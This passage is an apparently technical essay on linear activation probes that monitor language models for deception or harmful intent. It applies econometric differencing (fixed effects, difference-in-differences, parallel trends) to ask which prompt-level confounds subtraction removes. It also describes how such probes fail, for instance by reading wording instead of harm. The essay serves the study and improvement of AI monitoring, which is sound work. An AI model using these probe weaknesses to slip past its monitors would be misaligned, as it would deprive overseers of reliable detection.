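# Differencing activation probes: which prompt-level confounds subtraction removes and which it leaves

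## What a probe reads, and what economists subtract

An activation probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to read a property such as deception or harmful intent from the numbers a language model computes while processing text. A developer can use a probe as a monitor by running it on a model in use and raising an alarm when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. Such monitors need little extra computation, because the model has already done most of it, and they might catch something that does not show in the model's written answer.

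If the deceptive examples in a probe's training data differ from the honest ones in topic or wording, the probe may detect that difference rather than deception and still score well on test data of the same kind. Economists who study workers and firms have a similar problem, and when they can measure the same worker twice, they often address it by subtracting one measurement from the other. Researchers subtract activations too, in several ways. Whether a given subtraction removes the unwanted feature depends on how the model represents that feature.

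### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, and it is where most probes take their readings. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update as

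$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_t),$$

where $h_t^{l}$ is the residual stream at token position $t$ after layer $l$. The stream after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added. According to Elhage and colleagues, information persists once a layer has added it, unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do delete. So a trace of the topic that enters early will often still be present late.

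John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why the architecture does not guarantee that topic sits in one term of the sum and the concept of interest in another. Every layer computes its addition as a nonlinear function of the stream so far, so topic can influence what every later layer adds. For example, if an experimenter adds a vector $v$ at layer 10, the stream at layer 20 does not simply move by $v$, because the additions from layers 11 to 20 also change.

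### From activations to a score

A linear probe has a direction $w$, a vector with the same number of entries as the activation $h$. Its score is the dot product $w \cdot h$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The probe classifies a prompt as positive when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The simplest way to choose $w$ is the difference-in-means direction, the average activation of one class minus the average activation of the other. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built harmful-request probes this way from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, and scaled the direction to unit length. Schwarz set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 further harmful requests, aiming to catch about 95% of such requests. The main alternative is to fit $w$ by logistic regression. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than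 the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports the cosine between the directions from the two methods, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. With 100 curated examples it was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the token position, and with 2,000 examples it was 0.21 to 0.32. The difference-in-means direction is easier to reason about because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, but a probe fitted by logistic regression on plenty of data may point in a different direction.

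Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 5, 7 and 9 and three harmless ones score 2, 4 and 6. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine comparisons, all except 5 against 6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on any threshold, which is convenient in research but less so for a monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor that screens a million harmless prompts a day raises 10,000 false alarms. For this reason, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) grades its probes mainly on a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates.

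A high AUROC also doesn't show what the direction represents. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) acknowledges that its mean-difference probes identify a direction that separates harmful from benign prompts under one way of extracting activations, and that this direction may not be the feature the model uses.

### The prompt-level confound

Suppose an engineer trains a harmful-request probe on questions about breaking into computers, labeled harmful, and questions about cooking, labeled harmless. Suppose too that each activation is a topic part plus, for harmful requests, a harm part $\delta$, plus noise that averages out. The difference-in-means direction is then

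$$w = (a_{\text{hacking}} - a_{\text{cooking}}) + \delta.$$

This dataset can't separate the two terms, because a probe that reads only the topic scores as well on held-out questions from the same collection as a probe that reads only the harm. The topic probe's errors appear later, when it flags a system administrator's question about how to tell whether someone has broken into a server and misses a question about hiding poison in a stew. Topic is a prompt-level confound here, meaning a feature of the prompt, such as its topic, length or style, that correlates with the label and that a probe can read instead of the label.

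Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of several open models to separate malicious from benign prompts, and accuracy on prompts from the same datasets exceeded 98%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained with one common set of malicious prompts classified only 20.6% of these rewrites as harmless. When the researchers also paraphrased the rewrites, the figure rose to 96.0%. The probe had learned, to a large extent, how malicious prompts are worded. A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short word sequences, without using the model's activations, reached accuracies between 84% and 100% on the original task.

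Deception probes have related problems. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that probes trained on a contrasting pair of instructions and a simple dataset can perform well, yet pick up spurious correlations and flag responses that are not deceptive.

The engineer could make topic less of a confound by adding harmless questions about hacking and harmful ones about cooking, but that wouldn't help with confounds nobody has thought of. Subtraction looks attractive here because it can remove a feature without anyone having to name or measure it.

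### How economists compare workers with themselves

Panel data are repeated measurements of the same units, such as the yearly earnings of the same workers. One well-known use began in the early 1970s, when the economist Orley Ashenfelter directed an office at the US Department of Labor that had to find out whether a federal job-training program raised its participants' incomes. His staff linked the program's records to quarterly Social Security earnings data. Ashenfelter (2014) recalls in *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the U.S. Department of Labor* that participants earned less than a random sample of workers after the program, but had also earned less before it. Comparing the two groups only after the program would have made the training look harmful. The obvious remedy was to compare participants' earnings before and after the program.

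In symbols, let $Y_{it}$ be the earnings of worker $i$ in year $t$, and let $D_{it}$ be 1 if the worker has had the training by then and 0 otherwise. The standard model, in the notation of Scott Cunningham's textbook chapter *Causal Panel Designs*, is

$$Y_{it} = \delta D_{it} + u_i + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the effect of training and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever else happens to the worker that year. The term $u_i$ is the worker's fixed effect, the part of the measurement that belongs to this worker and is the same every time: schooling, family background, ability, and anything else that does not change over the period. If people with a low $u_i$ are likelier to enroll, a plain comparison of trained and untrained workers mixes $u_i$ with $\delta$. Now take a first difference, one measurement of a unit minus another measurement of the same unit. For a worker who trains between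 year 1 and year 2,

$$Y_{i2} - Y_{i1} = \delta + (u_i - u_i) + (\varepsilon_{i2} - \varepsilon_{i1}) = \delta + (\varepsilon_{i2} - \varepsilon_{i1}).$$

The fixed effect has gone, and nobody had to know what was in it.

With more than two measurements economists usually prefer group demeaning, which subtracts from each measurement the average over its group, here all the years of one worker. The average contains $u_i$ in full, because the average of a constant is that constant:

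$$Y_{it} - \bar{Y}_i = \delta (D_{it} - \bar{D}_i) + (u_i - u_i) + (\varepsilon_{it} - \bar{\varepsilon}_i).$$

With exactly two measurements, demeaning turns the later one into half the first difference, so demeaning and differencing carry the same information. Cunningham's chapter shows how much the correction can matter by reproducing a 1997 study by Cornwell and Rupert, in which married men appeared to earn about 8.3% more than unmarried ones. Comparing each man only with himself reduced the figure to 5.6%, and further controls for job tenure and years of marriage reduced it to 3.3%, no longer distinguishable from zero at the usual level.

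A worker's own past cannot reveal what would have happened without the training. Wages may have risen for everybody. Suppose trainees earned 10,000 dollars on average before the program and 13,000 after it, while workers in a comparison group went from 16,000 to 18,000. The comparison afterwards puts trainees 5,000 behind, and the comparison with themselves puts them 3,000 ahead. If the 2,000 gained by the comparison group reflects the general rise in wages, the program accounts for 1,000. This is difference-in-differences, the change in one group minus the change in a comparison group. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences*, write it as

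$$\tau = E[Y_{i2} - Y_{i1} \mid D_i = 1] - E[Y_{i2} - Y_{i1} \mid D_i = 0],$$

with $D_i = 1$ for the trained group. The first subtraction removes each worker's fixed effect and the second removes the change common to both groups, provided that without training both would have changed by the same amount, an assumption economists call parallel trends. In the Labor Department's data it was doubtful. Ashenfelter found that participants' earnings tended to fall steeply just before they enrolled, so the estimate depended on which months counted as "before", and he concluded that only random assignment would settle the matter.

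### From workers to prompts

The same algebra works on activations if the prompt takes the worker's place. Write the activation of prompt $p$ at measurement $k$ as

$$h_{pk} = \alpha_p + \delta D_{pk} + \varepsilon_{pk},$$

where every term except $D_{pk}$ is now a vector, $\alpha_p$ holds whatever is constant about the prompt, and $D_{pk}$ is 1 when deception or harmful intent is present. A first difference removes $\alpha_p$, including its topic and style. Because a linear probe is a dot product, $w \cdot (h_{p2} - h_{p1})$ equals $w \cdot h_{p2} - w \cdot h_{p1}$, and it makes no difference whether one subtracts the activations or the scores.

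No published work appears to apply the whole panel framework to probes, so the mapping in the table below is derived by analogy. The table's first row is the economists' case.

| Subtraction | Unit | Repeated measurements | "Treatment" | Computable for a single live prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | Worker | Earnings in different years | Job training | (does not apply) |
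| Paired answers | Question | The same question with an honest and a deceptive answer | Deception | Usually no, because only one answer exists |
| Layers | Prompt | Residual stream at an earlier and a later layer | Deception or harmful intent, as far as later layers represent it | Yes, from one run of the model |
| Token positions | Conversation | Residual stream at an earlier and a later token | Deception or harmful intent that begins in between | Yes, once the later token exists |
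| Model versions | Prompt | The same text run through a reference model and the monitored one | Deception or harmful intent that only the monitored version represents | Yes, at the cost of a second run |

The paired row is the closest to a controlled experiment. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for example, gives a model the same factual statements under truthful, deceptive and neutral instructions. Each statement then has three activations, and a researcher could demean them by subtracting their average. For layers, the year before training corresponds to a layer where the model does not yet represent the concept. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that deception probes were close to chance in early layers and performed best in the middle ones, so an early layer is at least a plausible "before". But Millimet and Bellemare point out in *Fixed Effects and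 Causal Inference* that the longer the period a panel covers, the less stays constant for fixed effects to remove. Likewise, a prompt's topic is less likely to contribute the same vector at layers 2 and 30 than at layers 14 and 15.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) already uses part of this logic. It compares directions built from different training datasets by taking the dot product of each with a gradient computed on the same test item. If $g$ is the gradient and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the directions, the difference between the two results is $g \cdot (d_1 - d_2)$, which still depends on $g$. Subtraction removes terms added to both measurements but not factors that multiply both, so an item with a larger gradient gives a larger difference, unless one divides out the gradient's size by using cosines, which the paper also reports. The algebra therefore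 doesn't fully support the paper's statement that subtraction exactly cancels the item's topic, difficulty and gradient size.

The last column of the table matters most for monitors. A live request to write malware arrives without a harmless twin, so a developer can subtract pairs while training the probe but must then apply it to a single activation. The score of that activation is

$$w \cdot h_p = w \cdot \alpha_p + w \cdot \delta D_p + w \cdot \varepsilon_p,$$

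and the prompt's fixed effect is back in the first term, unless $w$ happens to be perpendicular to it. Schwarz's results show how much such a term can matter, although those probes came from unpaired data. On 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic, AUROC across five models was between 0.701 and 0.860. Pair ranking, the share of pairs in which the harmful request outscores its own partner, was higher, between 0.829 and 0.929. A gap in that direction means that partners' scores rise and fall together from one pair to the next, and the topic they share is the natural suspect. Pair ranking is unaffected by such a shared baseline, but a monitor with one threshold for all prompts is not. On Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold set on the training sources blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

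## The assumptions under which subtraction cancels a confound

Subtracting one measurement of a prompt from another removes only what the two have in common. Econometricians have worked out when this removes a confound, mostly for data on earnings, wages and insurance rates. Applying their conditions to probe scores is reasoning by analogy.

### A score in four parts

Let $s_{pk} = w \cdot h_{pk}$ be a probe's score for prompt $p$ at measurement $k$, where the two measurements might be an early and a late layer. Split the score into four parts:

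$$s_{pk} = a_p + m_k + c\,D_{pk} + e_{pk}.$$

The prompt effect $a_p$ is the probe's score for the prompt's fixed effect, $w \cdot \alpha_p$. Likewise, the concept effect $c$ is $w \cdot \delta$, and $e_{pk}$ is the remainder. The new term is the measurement effect $m_k$, which shifts every prompt's score by the same amount, for instance because activations are larger in later layers.

Prompt effects can be large. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) uses linear probes at many sites in five models to look for differences between kinds of exam questions. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, four of the models had between 70 and 92 sites with statistically significant results. Regressing six simple prompt features, such as token count, out of the activations eliminated all of these results. On the related MMLU benchmark, significant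 results survived the same adjustment in four of the five models. The adjustment may also have hidden real signals, because in a calibration test an adjusted probe missed every planted difference of up to two standard deviations.

A first difference removes all of $a_p$, including any features not listed. Subtracting the average change among honest prompts also removes $m_2 - m_1$. If deception is absent from the first measurement, the average remainder is $c$.

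### What can survive the subtraction

This result depends on the form of the equation. A more general version gives the prompt effect a weight $\lambda_k$ that may differ between measurements, and lets it change the size of the concept effect:

$$s_{pk} = \lambda_k a_p + m_k + c\,D_{pk} + \gamma\, a_p D_{pk} + e_{pk}.$$

Let $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ be the average prompt effects of the deceptive and the honest prompts, and let $\Delta \bar e_1$ and $\Delta \bar e_0$ be the average changes in their remainders. The difference-in-differences is then

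$$c + \gamma \bar a_1 + (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(\bar a_1 - \bar a_0) + (\Delta \bar e_1 - \Delta \bar e_0).$$

Every term after $c$ must be zero, unless the terms happen to cancel.

The term with $\gamma$ appears when the effects of topic and deception don't simply add, for example when a model represents lies about money more strongly than lies about the weather. In economics, *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (Gunsilius, 2025) reports the view that additivity is an artificial assumption in most settings that involve human behavior. Its example is a study of fast-food restaurants, which found that a higher minimum wage in New Jersey raised employment on average. A later analysis that let the effect vary found a gain at smaller restaurants and a loss at larger ones. John Hewitt writes in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that adding a vector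 to a language model's residual stream often has roughly the intended effect in later layers, perhaps because residual connections make such functions easy to learn. But he regards this as an empirical finding that researchers shouldn't take for granted.

The term with $\lambda_2 - \lambda_1$ is the confound, scaled down. If the topic has weight 1 in the early layer and 1.5 in the late one, half of the original topic gap between the groups remains after both subtractions. If the weights are equal, the term is zero whatever the size of the gap. It is also zero if the groups don't differ in topic, but then there is no confound to remove.

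The last term covers anything else that changes along with the concept. Suppose a conversation becomes deceptive just as its topic shifts from small talk to money. The later activation minus the earlier one then contains both changes, and a comparison group of honest conversations that never mention money won't remove the topic change.

The equation also assumes that the first measurement does not affect the second. If the later score also contains $\rho$ times the earlier one, the weight of the prompt effect in the later score rises from 1 to $1 + \rho$, and $\rho a_p$ remains after subtraction. Paired prompts meet this requirement because separate runs of a model share no memory, but two layers of one run do not, because the early layer feeds into the late one.

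### Parallel trends for activations

Economists usually fold these conditions into a single assumption about averages. Let $s_{pk}(0)$ be the score that prompt $p$ would get at measurement $k$ if deception were absent, and let $D_p = 1$ mark the deceptive prompts. Parallel trends, in the form that Roth and colleagues give, is then

$$E[s_{p2}(0) - s_{p1}(0) \mid D_p = 1] = E[s_{p2}(0) - s_{p1}(0) \mid D_p = 0].$$

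The right side is the average change among honest prompts, which we can measure. The left side is the change the deceptive prompts would have shown with the same topics and wording but without the deception, which we cannot observe. Equivalently, without the deception, the gap between the two groups would be the same at both measurements. The groups can differ in topic by any amount, as long as that difference adds the same amount to the gap at each layer.

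Roth and colleagues describe a second, often unstated assumption that the treatment has no effect before it begins, which economists call no anticipation. For layers, this means that the early activation does not yet represent deception. If it does, the difference-in-differences measures the late effect minus the early effect, and a concept represented equally strongly in both layers cancels out. Boxo and colleagues reported that deception probes in early layers have near-chance accuracy, which supports this assumption.

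Activations add a complication that earnings don't have. An activation has thousands of entries, and parallel trends can hold in one direction and fail in another. For a probe whose direction $w$ is already fixed, only that direction matters. An engineer who trains a new probe on the differenced activations needs much more. Training looks for directions in which the two groups changed by different amounts, and those include every direction in which the topic's weight changed. The difference-in-means direction computed from changes is

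$$w_{\Delta} = \delta + (\bar\alpha_{1,2} - \bar\alpha_{1,1}) - (\bar\alpha_{0,2} - \bar\alpha_{0,1}),$$

where $\delta$ is the concept's vector and $\bar\alpha_{d,k}$ is the average topic vector of group $d$ at measurement $k$. Any topic vector that grows or turns differently in the two groups becomes part of the probe.

### A worked example

Suppose a fixed probe gives these average scores:

| | Early layer | Late layer | Change |
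|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Deceptive prompts | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Gap | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Deceptive prompts score 3 units higher in the early layer and 5 units higher in the late layer. Difference-in-differences subtracts the early gap from the late one, leaving 2 units. This is the effect of deception if the early gap is due entirely to topic and the topic gap stays at 3 in the late layer.

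Suppose the topic signal grows by half between the layers, from 3 units to 4.5. Deception then accounts for only 0.5 of the late gap, and topic accounts for 1.5 of the 2 units in the difference-in-differences. If the topic signal grows by a factor $g$, the true effect of deception is $5 - 3g$, which reaches zero when $g$ is 5/3. If the topic signal fades by a third instead, the effect is 3, and the difference-in-differences understates it. All these cases produce the same four averages, so an engineer can't tell from them which case is real.

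There is also a reason to assume growth by half: the honest prompts' score grew by that much, from 2 to 3. If later layers multiply everything along $w$ by 1.5, the deceptive prompts would have reached 7.5 without any deception.

Equal weights look doubtful in real models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds with what the residual stream already contains, using ten math problems. After the first few layers, layers in the first half of the network mostly added vectors that point against the stream, which erases part of it. Around the middle this changed sharply, and later layers mostly added vectors that point along the stream, which strengthens what is there. Other Llama and Qwen models showed a similar pattern. If topic behaves like the stream as a whole, the difference between two layers will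 tend to understate deception in the erasing layers and overstate it in the second half. But the study measured the whole stream, and a particular topic direction may behave differently.

### Dependence on scale

Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. The honest score grows by a factor of 1.5 and the deceptive score by a factor of 1.6, so the effect nearly disappears on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count as equal changes. The table below repeats the calculation on four scales, assigning each prompt its group's average score.

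| Scale | Honest, early to late | Deceptive, early to late | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2 to 3 | 5 to 8 | +2 |
| Natural logarithm | 0.69 to 1.10 | 1.61 to 2.08 | +0.06 |
| Late scores divided by 2 | 2 to 1.5 | 5 to 4 | −0.5 |
| Logistic probability | 0.881 to 0.953 | 0.993 to 1.000 | −0.07 |

The last two rows even reverse the sign, and both correspond to things engineers do. A probe fitted by logistic regression can report a probability instead of a raw score, and a probability already near 1 has little room to rise. Rescaling activations to a common length amounts to dividing by 2 when the stream has doubled in length between the layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that the stream grows like this because layers keep adding to it. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, the length grows by about 4.5% per layer, enough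 to double in 16 layers.

The architecture doesn't determine whether raw or rescaled activations are the right ones to compare. In the models that Csordás and colleagues studied, each layer takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input but adds its output to the original. Raw activations are therefore on the scale of the layers' outputs, and rescaled activations are on the scale of their inputs. If there is a confound, parallel trends can't hold on both scales. Suppose the topic gap is $G$ in both layers on the raw scale. If rescaling halves the late layer's activations and leaves the early layer's unchanged, the late gap becomes $G/2$, which equals the early gap only if $G$ is zero.

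Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the choice of scale stops mattering. They consider every transformation that preserves the order of outcomes (or reverses it) and applies equally to both periods, such as taking logarithms. Parallel trends holds under all of them only if the whole distribution of untreated outcomes moves in parallel: for any threshold, the share of units below it must change by the same amount in both groups. This in turn requires that the distribution for group $d$ in period $k$ has the form

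$$F_{dk}(y) = \theta\, G_k(y) + (1 - \theta)\, H_d(y),$$

where $G_k$ depends only on the period, $H_d$ depends only on the group, and $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1.

If $\theta$ is 1, the groups are alike in each period, as they would be if the treatment were assigned at random, and subtracting across groups would be enough. If $\theta$ is 0, nothing changes over time except through the treatment, and subtracting across time would be enough. Values in between describe a mixture of these cases. In one of the paper's examples, half of the workers are young, with earnings that change over time but do not depend on the group, and half are older, with earnings that depend on the group but do not change. Average earnings then rise by 10.47 in both groups and average log earnings by 0.50, although one group starts out earning more than twice as much as the other. It's hard to see why prompts would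 divide up like this, and Roth and Sant'Anna show that no such mixture is possible if scores are normally distributed in each group and layer.

Their condition can be tested against data. If it holds, adding the honest prompts' late distribution to the deceptive prompts' early distribution and subtracting the honest prompts' early distribution gives the distribution that the deceptive prompts would have had in the late layer without deception. That distribution can't be negative anywhere. In the worked example, if all scores lie close to their averages, the implied distribution is negative around 2, because the honest prompts leave that area and there are no deceptive prompts there to subtract them from. Roth and Sant'Anna found the same problem in data on state minimum wages from 2007 to 2015, which implied a negative number of workers earning roughly 5 to 7 dollars an hour. They found no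 violation for 2010 to 2015, but they warn that passing the test does not prove the choice of scale harmless.

Changes-in-changes, the method behind the later minimum-wage analysis, uses ranks, so it doesn't require choosing a scale. For a deceptive prompt that scores 5 in the early layer, it finds the rank a 5 would have among the honest prompts' early-layer scores. Its prediction is the honest score with the same rank in the late layer. This requires honest prompts with early scores around 5. If they all score around 2, the method can't make this prediction.

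### Earlier trends as evidence

Economists with several years of data from before a program starts usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel during those years. A similar check for layers is whether the two groups' scores move in parallel through the layers before deception becomes readable.

Parallel movement in the early layers doesn't prove the assumption. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang. Boys and girls grow at similar rates until about age 13 and then diverge, but this doesn't show that bar mitzvahs, which happen at about that age, make boys taller. A similar coincidence could occur in a language model. If the middle layers compute both what a text is about and whether it is deceptive, the topic gap may stay constant through the early layers and widen at the same layers where the model begins to represent deception. The change that Csordás and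 colleagues found near the middle of the network is another reason to doubt that trends in the early layers continue in later ones.

The assumption also does not require parallel trends in earlier layers. Suppose the topic gap grows from 1 to 3 over the first five layers and then stays at 3. The early trends diverge, but the difference between layers 5 and 20 still removes the topic gap completely.

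The check can also miss a real problem. Suppose the program has no effect, but the groups drift apart steadily, with the same size of drift and the same noise before and after the program starts. If the check detects the drift half the time, the final comparison will also show a false effect half the time, ten times the usual 5% error rate. In simulations based on papers in three leading economics journals, Roth found that such drifts often biased results by as much as the estimated effect or more. Analyzing only the cases that pass the check can make the bias worse.

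Probe researchers can easily reduce the noise by running more prompts. But Roth and colleagues expect that, with enough precision, a test will nearly always reject exactly parallel trends, so it is more useful to ask how large the departure is. They describe a method by Rambachan and Roth that assumes the later departure is at most $M$ times the largest earlier one. Suppose the gap between honest and deceptive prompts never moved by more than 0.5 between earlier layers. With $M = 1$, and ignoring sampling error, the effect in the worked example lies between 1.5 and 2.5. It could be zero only if $M$ is at least 4. A topic signal that grows from 3 to 4.5 corresponds to $M = 3$, so the effect could be as low as 0.5.

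### What causal diagrams can rule out

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Renson, Dukes and Shahn (2025), in *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies*, explain that such a diagram can't establish parallel trends because the assumption depends on the scale of the effects, which arrows don't show. A diagram can still be evidence against the assumption if the variables it connects are in fact correlated.

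Parallel trends does not hold if the first measurement affects the treatment and there is also unmeasured confounding. In a probe dataset, whether the early activations affect the label depends on how the label is defined. They have no effect if "deceptive" means that the prompt contains an instruction to lie, but they do if it means that the model's answer was a lie, because they helped produce that answer.

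The parallel trends assumption also fails when a confounder affects only one of the two measurements. In a very early layer, the activation at the last token may reflect little more than that token and its neighbors, while in a later layer it can reflect the topic of the whole prompt. Subtracting the early activation from the later one then leaves the topic in the difference.

Renson and colleagues also doubt parallel trends when the first measurement affects the second. Suppose the second outcome contains $\alpha$ times the first. In a simple model of this kind, parallel trends requires the confounding that reaches the second outcome by other routes to equal exactly $1 - \alpha$ times the original confounding. They can't think of a reasonable mechanism that would produce such a match. The residual stream partly provides one. Each layer adds to the stream, so the early score enters the late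 score with $\alpha$ equal to 1, and the confounding by other routes has to be zero. That is true only if the layers in between add nothing along $w$ that depends on the topic, and layers that read the topic may well add something that does.

When a diagram has none of these features, the shared confounders must still have the same additive association with both measurements (the requirement of equal weights). Renson and colleagues apply their approach to the expansion of Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes, and find no way to justify that requirement in advance. Nobody can observe how insurance rates would have changed in the states that expanded Medicaid if they had not done so. Probe researchers, however, can estimate the missing left side of the parallel-trends equation by writing honest prompts on the deceptive prompts' topics and measuring how their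 scores change between the layers, as long as those prompts differ from the deceptive ones only in being honest.

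## Subtracting paired prompts

Paired prompts are the most favorable case for subtraction because they let a probe researcher come close to observing the same question under both conditions. The researcher runs a model on the question twice, once with a true answer and once with a false one. An economist, by contrast, never observes the same worker in the same year both with and without training.

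### Building and normalizing contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts that differ, as far as possible, in one respect. The researcher runs the model on both texts, records the activation at the same layer and token position in each, and subtracts one activation from the other. After repeating this for many pairs, the researcher fits a probe to the differences.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this procedure to find which statements a model represents as true. They answered questions such as "Are cats mammals?" with both "Yes" and "No", which gives one true statement and one false one per question. In most experiments they recorded the last token's activation in the last layer.

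The subtraction removes the question's content but leaves two differences: one statement is true and the other false, and one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues first averaged the activations of all the "yes" statements and subtracted that average from each of them. They did the same for the "no" statements. To see what this does, let $D_i$ be 1 if "yes" is the right answer to question $i$ and 0 if it isn't. Leaving out noise,

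$$h_i^{\text{yes}} = \alpha_i + m_{\text{yes}} + \delta D_i, \qquad h_i^{\text{no}} = \alpha_i + m_{\text{no}} + \delta (1 - D_i),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the question's fixed effect, $m_{\text{yes}}$ and $m_{\text{no}}$ are the effects of the two words, and $\delta$ is the effect of truth. If $p$ is the share of questions whose right answer is "yes", the difference between the two normalized activations is

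$$2\delta (D_i - p).$$

The difference no longer contains the effects of the question or the word. When $p$ is one half, it is $+\delta$ if the right answer is "yes" and $-\delta$ if it is "no". With other values of $p$, normalization also distorts the truth signal. At $p = 3/4$ the differences are $0.5\delta$ and $-1.5\delta$, and if every right answer is "yes" they are all zero. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires knowing the right answers, even though their method fits the probe without them. The derivation also assumes that the effects add, which experiments with random words in the prompts give reason to doubt.

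The simplest probe Burns and colleagues fitted to the differences is the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. Its accuracy averaged 70.1% over ten datasets and five models. The paper's main method, which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, reached 71.2%. Reading the answer from the model's calibrated output gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. Once the pairs exist, the choice between the first two methods, neither of which uses labels, seems to matter little.

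### How pairing affects the fitted direction

Explicit subtraction makes no difference at all to a difference-in-means direction. Take $n$ pairs, and let $h_i^{T}$ and $h_i^{F}$ be the activations of the true and the false statement in pair $i$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^{T} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(h_i^{T} - h_i^{F}\right).$$

The difference of the two class means equals the mean of the paired differences, so a researcher would get the same direction without knowing which statements are paired. The question effects cancel because the researcher collected data in which each question appears once in each class. *FLIP* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, notes the same equivalence for regressions that compare the same items with and without an intervention.

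The identity fails if the classes aren't balanced within questions. Suppose question A has one true and four false answers, and question B has one of each. The average over true statements weights the two questions equally, while the average over false statements gives A a weight of 4/5. The difference of means then contains $0.3(\alpha_B - \alpha_A)$, which reflects only topic. Subtracting each question's mean before pooling removes this term.

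Pairing changes the results of logistic regression and principal component analysis (PCA), even with balanced data, because both methods depend on the spread of activations as well as their averages. Suppose an activation has two entries. Truth adds 2 to both. Topic shifts only the first entry, with a standard deviation of 3, and each entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The topic shifts and noise are normally distributed, and half of the right answers are "yes".

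PCA on the raw activations then finds a direction only about 6 degrees away from the first entry's axis, so it mostly reads topic. On the pair differences it weights both entries equally, as the truth vector does. The research group EleutherAI explains the change with a standard identity for the scores $A$ and $B$ of a pair's two members:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

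Topic raises or lowers both scores together, so the covariance term cancels the variance that topic adds.

Logistic regression on the raw activations gives the first entry a tenth of the second entry's weight, because topic makes the first entry unreliable. After demeaning, topic no longer varies, and the regression weights both entries equally.

### A clean direction and an uncleaned score

With balanced pairs and additive effects, the difference-in-means direction is exactly $\delta$, unaffected by the training prompts' topics. But the score of a single new prompt still includes that prompt's own effect, $\delta \cdot \alpha_p$, because subtraction does not make $\delta$ perpendicular to every topic in the prompts being monitored.

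| Probe | Pair ranking | AUROC on single statements |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, or logistic regression after demeaning | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression on raw activations | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The demeaned probe is better at telling which member of a pair is true but much worse at judging a statement alone. Demeaning removes the topic variation from the training data, so putting weight on the entry that topic shifts no longer increases the regression's training error. For a monitor, it may therefore be better to collect the training data in pairs but fit the probe to the raw activations. That conclusion comes from an invented example and depends on live prompts varying in the same way as the training prompts.

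Burns and colleagues avoid the problem by using both members of the pair at test time too. They average the probability that the "yes" statement is true with one minus the probability that the "no" statement is true, and answer "yes" if the average exceeds one half. This happens exactly when the "yes" statement has the higher normalized score, so whatever the question adds to both scores cancels. EleutherAI, which tested an extension of the PCA method, reports that taking the difference in scores is often necessary for good performance. This is always possible for a yes-no question, because the other answer can be appended, but a monitor that reads a finished reply usually has no paired statement to subtract.

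### Grouped and ungrouped probes compared

The broadest comparison of probes with and without grouping is an online write-up, *How well do truth probes generalise?* It trained eight kinds of probe on each of 18 datasets at ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, about 1,500 probes in all, and tested each probe on every dataset. Training used 400 questions, and testing used up to 2,000 others. Two of the methods, grouped PCA and grouped logistic regression, subtract the average activation of all answers to a question before fitting. The write-up notes that grouping would not change a difference-in-means probe.

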